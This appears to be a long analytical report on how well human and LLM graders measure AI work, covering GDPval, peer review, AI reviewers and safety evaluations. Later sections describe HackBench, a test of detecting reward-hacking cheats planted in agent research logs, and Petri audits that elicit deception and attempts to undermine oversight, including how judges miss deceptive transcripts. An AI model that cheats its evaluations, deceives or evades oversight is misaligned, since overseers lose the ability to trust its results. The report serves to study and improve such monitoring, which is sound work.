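Random grading errors push GDPval scores towards 50%, just as an LLM judge's errors make models look more alike. If there are no ties and graders pick the wrong deliverable 20% of the time, a model whose work is really better in 35% of comparisons scores 41%.

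Noisy grading makes parity easier to demonstrate, though it makes most other claims harder to demonstrate. Graders who tossed coins would give every model a win rate of about 50%, and with enough comparisons any model would pass the equivalence test. A study that claims parity therefore has to show that its graders would have noticed a difference. GDPval has some evidence of this, since GPT-4o's win rate of only 12.5% suggests that the graders could recognise much worse work, but this doesn't show how well they could detect a small difference.

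Errors that favour one side, such as giving attractive slides too much weight, can move a score in either direction.

### Equal quality and the ability to do the job

Even a precise win rate doesn't show how much better or worse each deliverable was. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review GPT-5 deliverables that had lost. The experts judged the model's work better than the professional's in about 23% of the ratings, and acceptable but weaker in just under half. They judged it bad or catastrophic in about 29%, including roughly 3% where it was catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud.

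A win rate counts all of these losses equally. A model could win 60% of comparisons with slightly better reports and still be a poor replacement for a professional if some of its losing reports would ruin a client. The researchers re-examined only losing deliverables, so their figures don't show how often a model won despite a dangerous error. They also don't report how often the professionals made serious mistakes, which they presumably do too.

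Appearance affected the scores as well. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. Prompting GPT-5 to check its work raised its win rate by 5 percentage points, and most of the prompt's instructions were about layout. Appearance may be relevant, since clear slides are part of a consultant's job, but a difference of a few points may have little to do with how well a model reasons.

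Whether a model could do the whole job also depends on work that the tasks leave out. Experts rated 89% of the tasks as well specified, and the model gets everything it needs at the start. It doesn't have to ask a client what they want, work with colleagues or use a company's own software. When OpenAI cut the prompts to 42% of their original length by removing details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. Five tasks per occupation are also a small sample of the work people in that occupation do.

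Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) makes a broader version of this criticism. It notes that models reached parity on GDPval soon after its release while the economic effects of AI remained muted, and attributes this to benchmarks favouring "clean" tasks over messy real work. Its author tried three of his own tasks on AI agents. Claude wrote an article for his newsletter, but after about forty comments it still had so many small errors that he would rather have started again. ChatGPT's browsing agent copied another article to a publishing site but made up the footnotes.

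This is one person's attempt at three deliberately difficult tasks, and agents have improved a great deal since February 2026. The muted economic effects are not strong evidence against GDPval either. Patwardhan and colleagues say that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, and they designed GDPval to measure what models can do before businesses adopt them. But they accept that the tasks are unrealistically self-contained and say they plan more interactive versions. The objection is right about jobs, but it exaggerates how much economic statistics can show about a model.

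The paper's own estimates show how much checking and redoing the work reduces the time saved. GPT-5 produced its deliverables about 90 times faster than the professionals, but someone has to check them, which took an average of 109 minutes, and redo any that aren't good enough. With GPT-5 succeeding 39% of the time, the average time per task falls from 404 minutes to about 360, a saving of only 11%. At GPT-5.5's success rate of 84.9%, the same calculation would give about 175 minutes. A professional would spend nearly two-thirds of that time checking, and the calculation assumes that the checker notices every failure.

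The result also depends on whether the professionals use AI. Zeinali and colleagues compared the model GLM 5.2 with experts working alone and with experts who used AI. The model matched or beat the experts who used AI about half as often as it did those working alone. Their LLM judge agreed with human experts on only 23 of 32 comparisons, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But many professionals now use AI, and a model that equals an unaided expert may add little to what they can already do.

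### GDPval-AA: comparing models with each other

Artificial Analysis' version, GDPval-AA, has no human deliverable in its comparisons. Each model does the 220 public tasks once, with the same tools, and an LLM judge compares two models' deliverables without knowing which model made which. Artificial Analysis counts ties as half-wins and calculates Elo ratings using a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for judges of imperfect quality. In November 2026, the ratings included:

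| Model | Developer | Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 1866 | 1840–1892 |
| Muse Wonder Full | Meta | 1857 | 1832–1882 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi | 1856 | 1829–1883 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 1830 | 1803–1857 |
| Qwen4 Max | Alibaba | 1809 | 1785–1833 |

The 10-point gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro implies that Claude would win 51.4% of their comparisons. Their intervals overlap so much that there may not be enough data to tell which model is better, but this doesn't show that they are equally good.

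An equivalence test needs an interval for the difference between the two ratings. If their errors are independent, the 95% interval is 10 ± √(26² + 27²), which puts Claude between 27 points behind and 47 points ahead. The 90% interval corresponds to a win rate for Claude of between 47% and 56%, which narrowly fails to establish parity, defined as a win rate within 5 percentage points of 50%.

The calculation is approximate because the errors in the two ratings are probably not independent. Both ratings depend on comparisons with many of the same opponents, on the same tasks. Errors that raise or lower both ratings together would cancel out in the difference, so its true interval could be narrower. Calculating that interval requires the original comparisons or the correlation between the errors, and the ranking includes neither.

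Two models can also differ even when their intervals overlap. The intervals for Muse Wonder Full and Qwen4 Max overlap by one point, but by the same calculation, the 95% interval for their 48-point gap is 13 to 83 points. That range excludes zero, so Meta's Muse Wonder Full is probably better on this test.

### What the intervals leave out

The intervals measure uncertainty in the ratings under the test's own rules. They don't cover how the ratings might change with different judges or if the models had other tools. They may also understate the uncertainty from having only one attempt per task, because each deliverable appears in several comparisons, and a single corrupted spreadsheet could make a model lose all of them. Grouping the comparisons by task can account for this, but Artificial Analysis doesn't say in its published method whether it does so.

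The most important omission is any mistake the judges share. GDPval was expensive because professionals spent an hour on each comparison, and GDPval-AA removes that step. OpenAI still recommends human experts for grading GDPval and does not consider its automated grader a full substitute for them. That grader agreed less with experts when it assessed OpenAI's stronger models.

Artificial Analysis has moved from one LLM judge to a panel of three, made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which makes the ranking less dependent on one developer's model. But only one of them grades each comparison, so the panel reduces the effect of one judge's bias but doesn't remove it. Suppose the Anthropic judge picks Claude's work in 60% of evenly matched comparisons and the other two pick it in 50%. Claude would win 53.3% overall, a lead of 23 Elo points, more than twice its lead over Kimi.

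That example is invented, and there may be no such bias. When Artificial Analysis checked a different panel of judges on its legal test, the judges showed little preference for models from their own families. A similar check on GDPval-AA would be useful, as would having professionals judge a sample of the closest comparisons.

The ratings also don't directly measure how models compare with professionals. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis introduced a human anchor, a fixed point on the scale related to human work, but it has since replaced this with a model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, set at 1600. Changing the anchor doesn't by itself affect the gaps between models, but readers can no longer tell from a rating how a model compares with a person. Even with the human anchor, LLM judges would have decided whether the human work was better.

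Artificial Analysis changed its calculation at the same time, so ratings from different versions are not comparable. In July, OpenAI reported ratings of 1,747.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1,759.6 for Claude Fable 5 on the earlier version. It gave no confidence intervals, although the gap implies a win rate of less than 52% for Claude Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol.

Artificial Analysis removed GDPval-AA from its main index of model intelligence in version 5.0. The index now includes AA-Briefcase, which partly addresses the complaint about self-contained tasks. Its 91 tasks come from simulated projects that last several weeks and include thousands of files, such as emails, interview transcripts and spreadsheets. The model has to work out which files matter, but it still does each task separately and can't ask anyone a question.

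## Research ideas and papers: checking judgments against later results

GDPval's graders judge a plan or a report when it is finished and never learn how it worked out. In research, graders can sometimes find out, because someone can run a proposed experiment or count a published paper's later citations. If graders record their scores before the results are known, comparing the two provides *predictive evidence* of validity. The result has to reflect the quality that the grade is meant to measure, and the grade should not have influenced the result. Few results in research fully meet both conditions.

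### Carrying out the ideas

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether experts can recognise a good research idea before anyone has tried it. In their 2024 study, 49 researchers wrote ideas for new ways of prompting language models, and an LLM agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated ideas on the same topics. Expert reviewers who didn't know the source rated the LLM's ideas as significantly more novel than the researchers'.

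For the follow-up, 43 researchers each carried out one of these ideas, 24 from the LLM and 19 from people. They chose their preferred topics and then received an idea at random, without learning where it came from. They could adjust the experiments but not the core method. They had three months, spent an average of 103 hours, and wrote a short paper on the results. Then 58 experts, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, reviewed the papers and code. Each project received four or five reviews.

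The table shows average scores out of 10, before and after the work:

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | LLM ideas, before | LLM ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The LLM's ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures. Their scores then fell significantly more on every measure, leaving them below the human ideas on all four. Regression to the mean, in which unusually high scores tend to fall on a second measurement, is unlikely to explain this because the researchers received ideas at random instead of the top-scoring ones.

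The study doesn't establish that the human ideas were better in the end, because none of the final differences is statistically significant when each idea counts as one observation. If all 181 reviews are counted as independent, the human ideas score significantly higher on everything except novelty. But reviews of the same project aren't independent, just as GDPval's nine comparisons per task aren't. The difference in how far the scores dropped is easier to detect because it adds the LLM ideas' early lead to their later deficit, which for effectiveness gives 1.17 + 0.66 = 1.83 points.

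Si and colleagues looked for other explanations. Researchers given LLM ideas spent less time on them than those given human ideas (94 hours against 113), but reviewers rated the code and its faithfulness to the original idea about the same for both groups. For six LLM ideas, the researchers replaced the proposed evaluations by people, such as native speakers of several languages, with cheaper automatic ones. One early reviewer had thought the work with native speakers could be a major contribution. Leaving out these six ideas did not change the conclusions.

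The reviewers' comments suggest a simpler reason. Before the experiments, reviewers often gave an idea credit because they assumed it would work. Afterwards they could see that it barely improved on a basic method, cost too much to run or had never been tested against a strong alternative.

The correlation between an idea's first and later scores is the most relevant measure of whether the first ratings were predictive. It was weak in most cases, and moderately negative for the excitement scores of the LLM's ideas. With only 24 LLM ideas, these correlations are very imprecise, but they give little reason to trust the first ratings.

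The second review is a better criterion than the first because the reviewers had seen experimental results, but it is still a set of opinions. For example, the novelty score of the LLM's ideas fell by a full point, even though running an experiment can't make an idea less original. Reviewers may have recognised earlier work once they saw the method in detail, or disappointing results may have lowered their opinion of everything else. The overall score after execution correlated highly with all the other scores, which fits the second explanation. The effectiveness scores are probably the most trustworthy because reviewers could base them on measurements.

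An idea that fails after one person spends a hundred hours on it might also succeed with more effort. A third of the 66 people who signed up to carry out ideas dropped out, nearly all for personal reasons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far behind current models, so the study is now more useful for testing reviewers than for measuring how good an LLM's ideas are.

### Two committees for the same papers

Scientists usually have to rely on peer review, in which other researchers judge a paper before publication. The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, have twice measured how reliable it is by sending about a tenth of submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) analyses the 2014 experiment, which Cortes and Lawrence had run. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin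 and colleagues, 2023) reports on the 2021 repeat, when the conference was more than five times as large.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by one committee | 43 | 203 |
| Accepted by neither | 101 | 580 |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |

In both years, about half of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other. The last row of the 2021 counts includes 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. The committees disagreed on 26.6% of the remaining papers.

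Many papers could reasonably have been accepted or rejected, so a disagreement doesn't always mean that one committee was wrong. If it did, the 2021 committees would have been wrong at least 11.5% of the time on average. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted decisions as consistent if a committee had marked the paper as borderline, disagreement fell to 16%. The committees agreed less about the very best papers. They picked 29 and 25 papers for special presentations and had only three in common.

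Cortes and Lawrence traced the inconsistency to individual reviewers. They split each score into the quality that reviewers agree on (variance 1.28), the reviewer's general harshness (0.24), and the reviewer's individual opinion of that paper (1.27). After they corrected for harshness, about half of the variation in a single score (1.28 / 2.55) came from the quality that reviewers agree on. They considered this consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees' average scores.

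The two figures don't match, because each committee averaged the scores of at least three reviewers. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a reliability of 0.50 for one reviewer becomes 0.75 for three, while 0.55 for three implies only about 0.29 for one. One possible reason is that reviewers on the same committee discussed the papers, which would bring their scores closer to each other but not to the other committee's. If so, much of what looked like shared judgment was agreement within one small group. This would also help explain why the second committee accepted only half of the first committee's choices, when a simulation by Cortes and Lawrence predicted about 62%.

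Organisers can also estimate this noise without a second committee. *The Review Lottery* (2026) does this for ICLR, another machine-learning conference. In its simulation with three reviewers per paper, the level of disagreement matches the 2021 result.

### Review scores and later citations

Seven years after the first experiment, Cortes and Lawrence counted citations to the conference's submissions. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, not significantly different from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not good ones. The most-cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

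*Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) suggests that the correlation is low among accepted papers because the committees had already rejected most of the low-scoring ones, leaving scores too close together to predict much. This probably explains part of the result. If scores follow a bell curve and their link with citations is equally strong at every score, a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers implies about 0.15 among accepted ones. The observed correlation is 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05, so the remaining gap is about two standard errors, near the limit of what chance would produce.

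Citations are also a flawed measure of quality. They don't measure industry's use of a method or its effect on public policy. Researchers may cite a paper because its topic is fashionable, its author is famous, or they want to point out a mistake in it. Acceptance brings attention, so a committee can partly make its own prediction come true. Comparing only accepted papers avoids this problem but narrows the range of scores.

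The reviewers' main score was for quality, including rigour, and wasn't meant to predict citations. A separate yes-or-no rating of potential impact had a correlation of 0.16 with later citations. The best predictor, at 0.25, was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers then find easier to use and cite. Something that shouldn't influence a grade can therefore also affect the outcome used to check it. A grader that rewarded only clarity would have looked better on this test than the reviewers' quality scores did.

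Authors seem to predict citations better than reviewers do. In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025), the papers that authors ranked highest among their own submissions to the 2023 ICML conference received twice as many citations over 16 months as those they ranked lowest. Authors know their work well, but they may also promote their favourite papers more, which would be another way for a judgment to affect the result it is checked against.

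Results vary with the outcome measured and the grader. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) found essentially no correlation between ICLR review scores and a measure of how far papers disrupted later research. Among the 1,000 most-cited accepted papers studied in *ReviewGuard* (2026), human ratings had a correlation of 0.18 with later citations, while an AI reviewer trained with long-term impact in mind reached 0.43. The AI reviewer was therefore better at predicting citations for these papers, but whether it is a better judge of research depends on how much of its advantage comes from recognising popular topics.

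### Grading each claim in a review

A review also contains claims that someone can check immediately. If a reviewer writes that a paper never corrects for a known bias, another scientist can look for the correction in the paper. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) used such checks to compare human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals.

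The study divided the reviews into 2,960 separate criticisms. The human reviews were the journals' own, and the AI reviews came from three models that could read each paper's supplementary files and code. Forty-five scientists in matching fields spent 469 hours judging the criticisms. They first decided whether each one was correct. If it was, they rated its significance from 0 to 2, and if it had at least some significance, they decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. A criticism that got the best rating at every stage counted as "fully positive". The scientists also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

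| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2's criticisms were wrong more often than the best human reviewer's, but its correct criticisms were more often important. An overall score would have hidden this trade-off. An editor might prefer the AI's review for finding possible problems and the human's for deciding whether to reject the paper, because a wrong criticism does more harm in that decision.

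The separate ratings also helped to show why the AI reviewers went wrong. Claude made a factual error when it criticised an air-pollution paper for not correcting a known bias, since the paper described the correction in an equation and several lines of text. GPT-5.2 was right that a particle-physics paper left out some details, but its criticism didn't account for the custom at CERN, the European physics laboratory, of keeping such details within the collaboration. AI reviewers may be most useful for work that people skip. One scientist, who rarely had time to read a paper's code, was impressed that GPT-5.2 had done so.

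The "fully positive" percentages probably overstate how well the AI reviewers did. The researchers limited each AI review to five criticisms, which gave the AI an advantage on this measure because it could submit only its strongest points, while human reviewers also listed small corrections. The researchers nevertheless described the limit as a stricter standard for the AI. In total, the best human reviewers received 544 fully positive ratings and GPT-5.2 received 259. The AI reviews also followed a set format, with quotations and comments under each claim, which may have helped their scores for evidence. The format would have made them easy to recognise, so the scientists probably knew which reviews came from an AI.

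The individual verdicts are uncertain too. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed about its correctness 85.8% of the time, but kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was only 0.28 because most criticisms were correct. They agreed about its significance 59.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.31. Breaking a review into claims makes some of them easy to check, but deciding whether a problem is significant still takes judgment.

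Grading a reviewer's claims also can't reveal what the reviewer missed, so Kim and colleagues compared the AI reviewers' criticisms with the human reviewers'. About 26% of the AI reviewers' points had no equivalent in any human review, and 82% of those were correct. But the AI reviewers were much more alike than the human reviewers were. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism in about 21% of the pairs compared, against 3% for two people. Together, the three AI reviewers raised only 46% of the human reviewers' specific criticisms. An editor who replaced all the human reviewers with AI would get plausible, important points but lose about half of what the human reviewers would have noticed.

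### Known-groups tests

Researchers can also give a grader a *known-groups test*. The grader marks two sets of work, one of which is better according to independent evidence, and should score that set higher. Researchers don't need to know the correct mark for any single piece, but they do need convincing evidence that one set is better.

Meta ran a test of this kind in September 2026, according to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026). The researchers removed a section, such as the abstract or introduction, from published computer-science papers and had an LLM write a replacement. An LLM judge then chose between the original and the replacement. The researchers showed the judge each pair in both orders and asked for replacements within about 15% of the original's length, so neither position nor length should explain the results.

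The judges preferred the AI's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When GPT-5.6 first wrote criteria for each task, the AI's version scored higher every time. Meta found that such criteria tended to penalise authors for deliberately leaving things out and reward broad coverage and fluent prose.

These preferences count against the judges only if the original sections were better. That is plausible, since experts wrote them about their own work and the papers were published, but publication is weak evidence about the quality of an introduction. The reported human judgments don't settle the question, because people compared two versions of Meta's model with each other. *on slop 1* describes a more direct comparison, in which the author ranked passages without knowing their source. He preferred the human text to an LLM's rewrite 90% of the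 time, while an LLM judge preferred it 5% of the time. However, this result depends on one person's taste.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), Meta's October technical report, presents a method as a way to make AI research agents communicate better with people. The method changes the grading criteria until the expert's version scores higher. An LLM writes a rubric, and the researchers check whether it scores the original sections above the replacements. If it doesn't, they revise the instructions for writing rubrics. They then train a model to score well on the new rubrics and repeat the process with the model's improved writing. In a preliminary trial with 13 papers, five of them held back for checking, the original sections went from 4.2 points behind to 2.76 points ahead over seven rounds.

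The trained model scored 9.6 on the least favourable of three rubrics for papers, on a scale where human writing scored 10. On Wikipedia articles, training raised its score only from 2.7 to 4.0. The human evidence is 38 blind judgments. The researchers preferred the trained model to the untrained one 16 times out of 18 on sections of their own papers, and readers of short stories did so 19 times out of 20. These results are good evidence that training improved the writing, at least to those readers' taste, but they don't show that it matched the experts' writing.

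The revised rubrics may also reward signs of human authorship instead of quality, because the researchers adjusted them until people's writing beat the AI's. A program that only detected AI text would pass that test perfectly. The rubrics need a new test that compares writing by the same kind of author, such as the early drafts and published versions of researchers' introductions. If the published versions scored higher, the rubrics would be much more likely to measure good writing.

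### When no result will ever arrive

Some judgments have no later result to check them against. Most research proposals will never be carried out, and when a company drops a plan on an adviser's recommendation, it never learns how the plan would have turned out. Graders can still be tested on smaller questions that have answers.

One method is to plant flaws in otherwise good work, as Farrow and colleagues did with medical answers. Li and colleagues used it to test whether an LLM could spot *reward hacking*, in which an agent raises its score by cheating, for example by adding the test data to its training data. They took records of real machine-learning research runs by AI agents, inserted cheating commands, and changed the later output to match. Two LLMs checked the results, and people settled their disagreements.

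The resulting test, HackBench, has 128 records with planted cheating and 41 in which the agent really cheated. A typical record has 264 commands, only one of which is a cheat. Claude Opus 5 did best of the eight models tested, with an F1 score of 64.9 out of 100. F1 falls when a grader misses cheats and when it flags legitimate commands. The researchers know which commands they planted, so they can calculate this score without judging how good the research was.

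Planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than real ones, so it makes sense to include both. The real examples are also biased, because the researchers used an LLM to search for them and would have missed any it overlooked. Every record in HackBench contains cheating, so the test doesn't measure how often a model would accuse an honest agent. A fairer test of a grader would mix flawed and sound work.

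Consistency checks need even less preparation. A researcher can ask an LLM judge whether proposal A is more promising than proposal B, and in a separate conversation whether B is more promising than A. If the judge answers yes to both, at least one answer is wrong. If this happens with 30 of 100 pairs, at least 30 of the judge's 200 answers are wrong, an error rate of at least 15%. The researcher can calculate this minimum without knowing which proposals are better. The true error rate could be much higher, since consistent answers can also be wrong.

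Rephrasing a question works in the same way, as long as the meaning doesn't change. Relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" is a clean test because the labels can't affect the right answer, yet it changed some LLMs' moral judgments. A careful judge might have good reason to respond differently if "risky" were changed to "ambitious", so that change wouldn't be a clean test.

A third method is *adversarial critique*, in which another person or model tries to find what is wrong with the work. It is most useful when the critic has to make specific claims that someone else can check. Li and colleagues also had an AI agent create tests for other AI agents, with an LLM reviewing each version. A low score could mean that a test was difficult or that it was broken. The reviewer found one test whose files gave away the answers. In another case, the agent had cited a book chapter but saved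 a copy of a university's home page, which anyone could confirm by opening the file.

The same model created the tests, took them and reviewed them, so it may have missed the kinds of flaws it tends to produce. Critics also make false accusations, as Claude did about the air-pollution paper, so the author should have a chance to reply before anyone lowers the grade. If a critic finds no flaws, the strength of that evidence depends on how many planted flaws the same critic catches in similar work.

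## Safety decisions: from a grade to a claim about what a model can do

Graded answers are often the best evidence a developer has when deciding whether a model is safe to release, or whether to rely on its analysis of a safety problem. But a grade applies to one piece of work, while the decision depends on what the model will do later, for other people and in other conditions.

Michael Kane, an American specialist in educational measurement, devised a way to set out the reasoning that connects the two. Under the argument-based approach to validity, which he proposed in 1992, anyone who wants to act on a test score first writes down each inference that leads from the candidate's performance to the decision. They then look for evidence for each inference, starting with the most doubtful. The argument usually has four steps, shown here for an AI agent that a company might allow to run safety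 experiments without supervision:

| Step | Inference | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring: from performance to score | A report marked 8 out of 10 is a good report | Graders who agree, notice planted flaws and ignore irrelevant influences such as length |
| Generalisation: from score to expected score | The agent would average about 8 on similar tasks | Enough tasks, fairly chosen from a defined set, with repeated attempts and an interval |
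| Extrapolation: from expected score to real-world ability | The agent can run real experiments well | Tasks that resemble the work, and results from the work itself |
| Decision: from ability to action | The company should let the agent work unsupervised | The consequences of each choice, including the cost of being wrong |

Excellent evidence for one step can't make up for missing evidence at another. Three experts might agree perfectly on how to grade the agent's reports on five tidy experiments, but the agent might still be unable to cope when a real experiment crashes halfway through. Adding a fourth expert would strengthen the evidence for the scoring step, but it wouldn't show whether the agent can handle a crash.

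### How often benchmarks supply the evidence

For Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts examined 445 articles that introduced new tests, or benchmarks, for language models. The articles appeared at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. The researchers did not organise their review around Kane's steps, but several of their findings fit them:

| Step | What the benchmark's designers did | Share of benchmarks |
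|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Compared answers with an exact key, at least in part | 81.3% |
| Scoring | Used an LLM judge, at least in part | 17.1% |
| Generalisation | Chose at least some tasks at random | 17.1% |
| Generalisation | Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Extrapolation | Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Extrapolation | Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |

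Most of these benchmarks have an answer key, so scoring is fairly easy, but there is less evidence for the later steps. Designers who don't choose tasks at random often choose convenient ones, which can distort the result in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't predict how a model will handle larger numbers.

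In the review, 53.4% of the articles offered some evidence of construct validity. This count is generous because it includes articles whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. The review covers only the claims the articles make, so it has no figure for the decision step.

All these percentages are approximate, because chance-corrected agreement averaged only 0.52 on the 46 articles that the team reviewed twice. The review covers academic work up to 2024, so the tests that AI companies now use for safety decisions may be better or worse.

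### Nearly half of delegated research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) measures how coding agents are speeding up the company's own research and where they still perform unevenly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often agents completed tasks without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

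The scoring step depends on who decided that a task was complete. OpenAI had described its approach two months earlier in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). An "agentic classifier", an AI agent acting as a judge, decided whether the coding agents had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome remained uncertain. The November comparison uses an updated method, so some of this may have changed.

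Leaving out uncertain outcomes can change an estimated success rate considerably. Suppose the judge grades 100 tasks and finds 37 successes, 43 failures and 20 uncertain outcomes. The reported success rate is 37 out of 80, or 46%. The true rate is 37% if all the uncertain tasks were failures and 57% if they were all successes.

The judge can also be wrong about the outcomes it considers certain. If it passes 90% of successes but also 20% of failures, a reported success rate of 46% corresponds to a true rate of about 37%. OpenAI could measure those error rates by asking researchers, for a random sample of tasks, whether they used the agent's work and whether it held up a month later. In September OpenAI called its measurements preliminary and said success rates are "complex to develop and validate".

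OpenAI has an advantage over most benchmark designers at the generalisation step because it can sample the requests its researchers actually make. For the September figures, it took a random 2% of conversations from January to July, according to a comment under the LessWrong post on *Research acceleration*. A random sample like this is good evidence about the tasks researchers delegate.

But researchers decide what to delegate, and OpenAI cautioned in November that their choices may have changed. From August to mid-October, the agents' estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work, and monitoring went from 20% to 40% of the total, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. Task lengths are also estimates. If they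 are too high, some tasks in the two-to-four-hour group would take a person only an hour.

These tasks are real work, so extrapolating from them to real work is easier than for almost any benchmark. Treating 46% as the share of AI research that agents can do is a much harder extrapolation. OpenAI reported in September that high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of the agents' output. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that the researchers OpenAI interviewed still criticised the agents' research judgment. Those researchers credited people with the ideas they discussed from the work on GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

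In September OpenAI reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. The November estimates count only successes without intervention, which is the right measure for a claim that agents can work alone.

How much the exact figure matters depends on the decision. A government deciding whether to prepare for faster AI progress can learn a lot from the upward trend, provided the change of method and the shift in tasks don't explain it. It hardly matters for that decision whether the October rate was 37% or 57%. A research manager who wants to stop checking the agents' work instead needs to know how often a failed task looks like a successful one.

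The figure is also weak evidence of how much faster research is going. Even if agents took over 46% of all research work and did it instantly, the remaining 54% would limit the speed-up to 1 / 0.54, or about 1.9 times. The actual 46% covers only tasks of a certain length that researchers chose to hand over.

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings, which is a serious scoring problem. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, looked at results instead and found that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It judged that AI assistance probably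 explained most of the increase.

METR's approach avoids judging whether each task succeeded. But the assessment was not a controlled experiment, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative, and faster progress on clearly defined tasks may not carry over to vaguer ones. Still, an outside group was able to estimate the effect of AI-assisted research without grading the research itself, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to measure such research.

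### Audits in which one model judges another

Companies also use LLM judges to look for signs that a model would deceive people or resist their control. Anthropic released an open-source tool for this, Petri, in October 2025 and has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Petri, an auditor model simulates a scenario and talks to the model under test, and a judge model then scores the transcript.

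In a pilot of Petri, the auditor used 111 starting instructions to test 14 leading models, and drew out behaviour such as deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse. Anthropic explains that LLM judges scored each conversation on several safety-related qualities, and that people reviewed the most worrying transcripts.

Reviewers who read only the transcripts a judge flags can correct its false alarms but not its misses. Suppose a model behaves deceptively in 50 of 1,000 transcripts, and the judge flags 40 transcripts, 30 of them correctly. The reviewers read those 40, dismiss the 10 false alarms and conclude that the judge is fairly accurate, but they never see the 20 deceptive transcripts it missed.

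To find deceptive transcripts that the judge missed, reviewers have to read transcripts it did not flag. A random sample of 100 from the 960 unflagged transcripts would contain about two deceptive ones on average, but about one such sample in nine would contain none. Validating an audit judge against people therefore requires reading many transcripts, most of them harmless. The reviewers should also score the transcripts before seeing the judge's scores, since Zheng and colleagues found that people often changed their minds after reading GPT-4's verdict.

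Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, offer a way to use such human scores. The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Their method estimates the judge's biases and the differences between the tested models together, using a family of statistical models called Bayesian generalised linear models. These treat each score as depending on the grader (such as whether it is a person or an LLM) and on the thing graded (such as its length or which model wrote it). In its simplest form, a model of this kind could be

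score = average + tested model + grader + (grader × tested model) + (grader × length) + remainder

The terms in brackets let a grader be harsh on one model and lenient on another, or favor long answers more than other graders do. Examiners use the Rasch model to correct for harsh markers, but its usual form gives each marker a single severity, so it can't represent these differences.

Suppose people and an LLM judge both score transcripts from two models for deceptiveness, from 1 to 10:

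| | Model A | Model B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| LLM judge | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The judge scores model A one point too low and model B one point too high, so it misses the whole difference between them. It still looks unbiased overall, because the two errors cancel out and its average matches the human average. The grader-by-model term would capture these errors.

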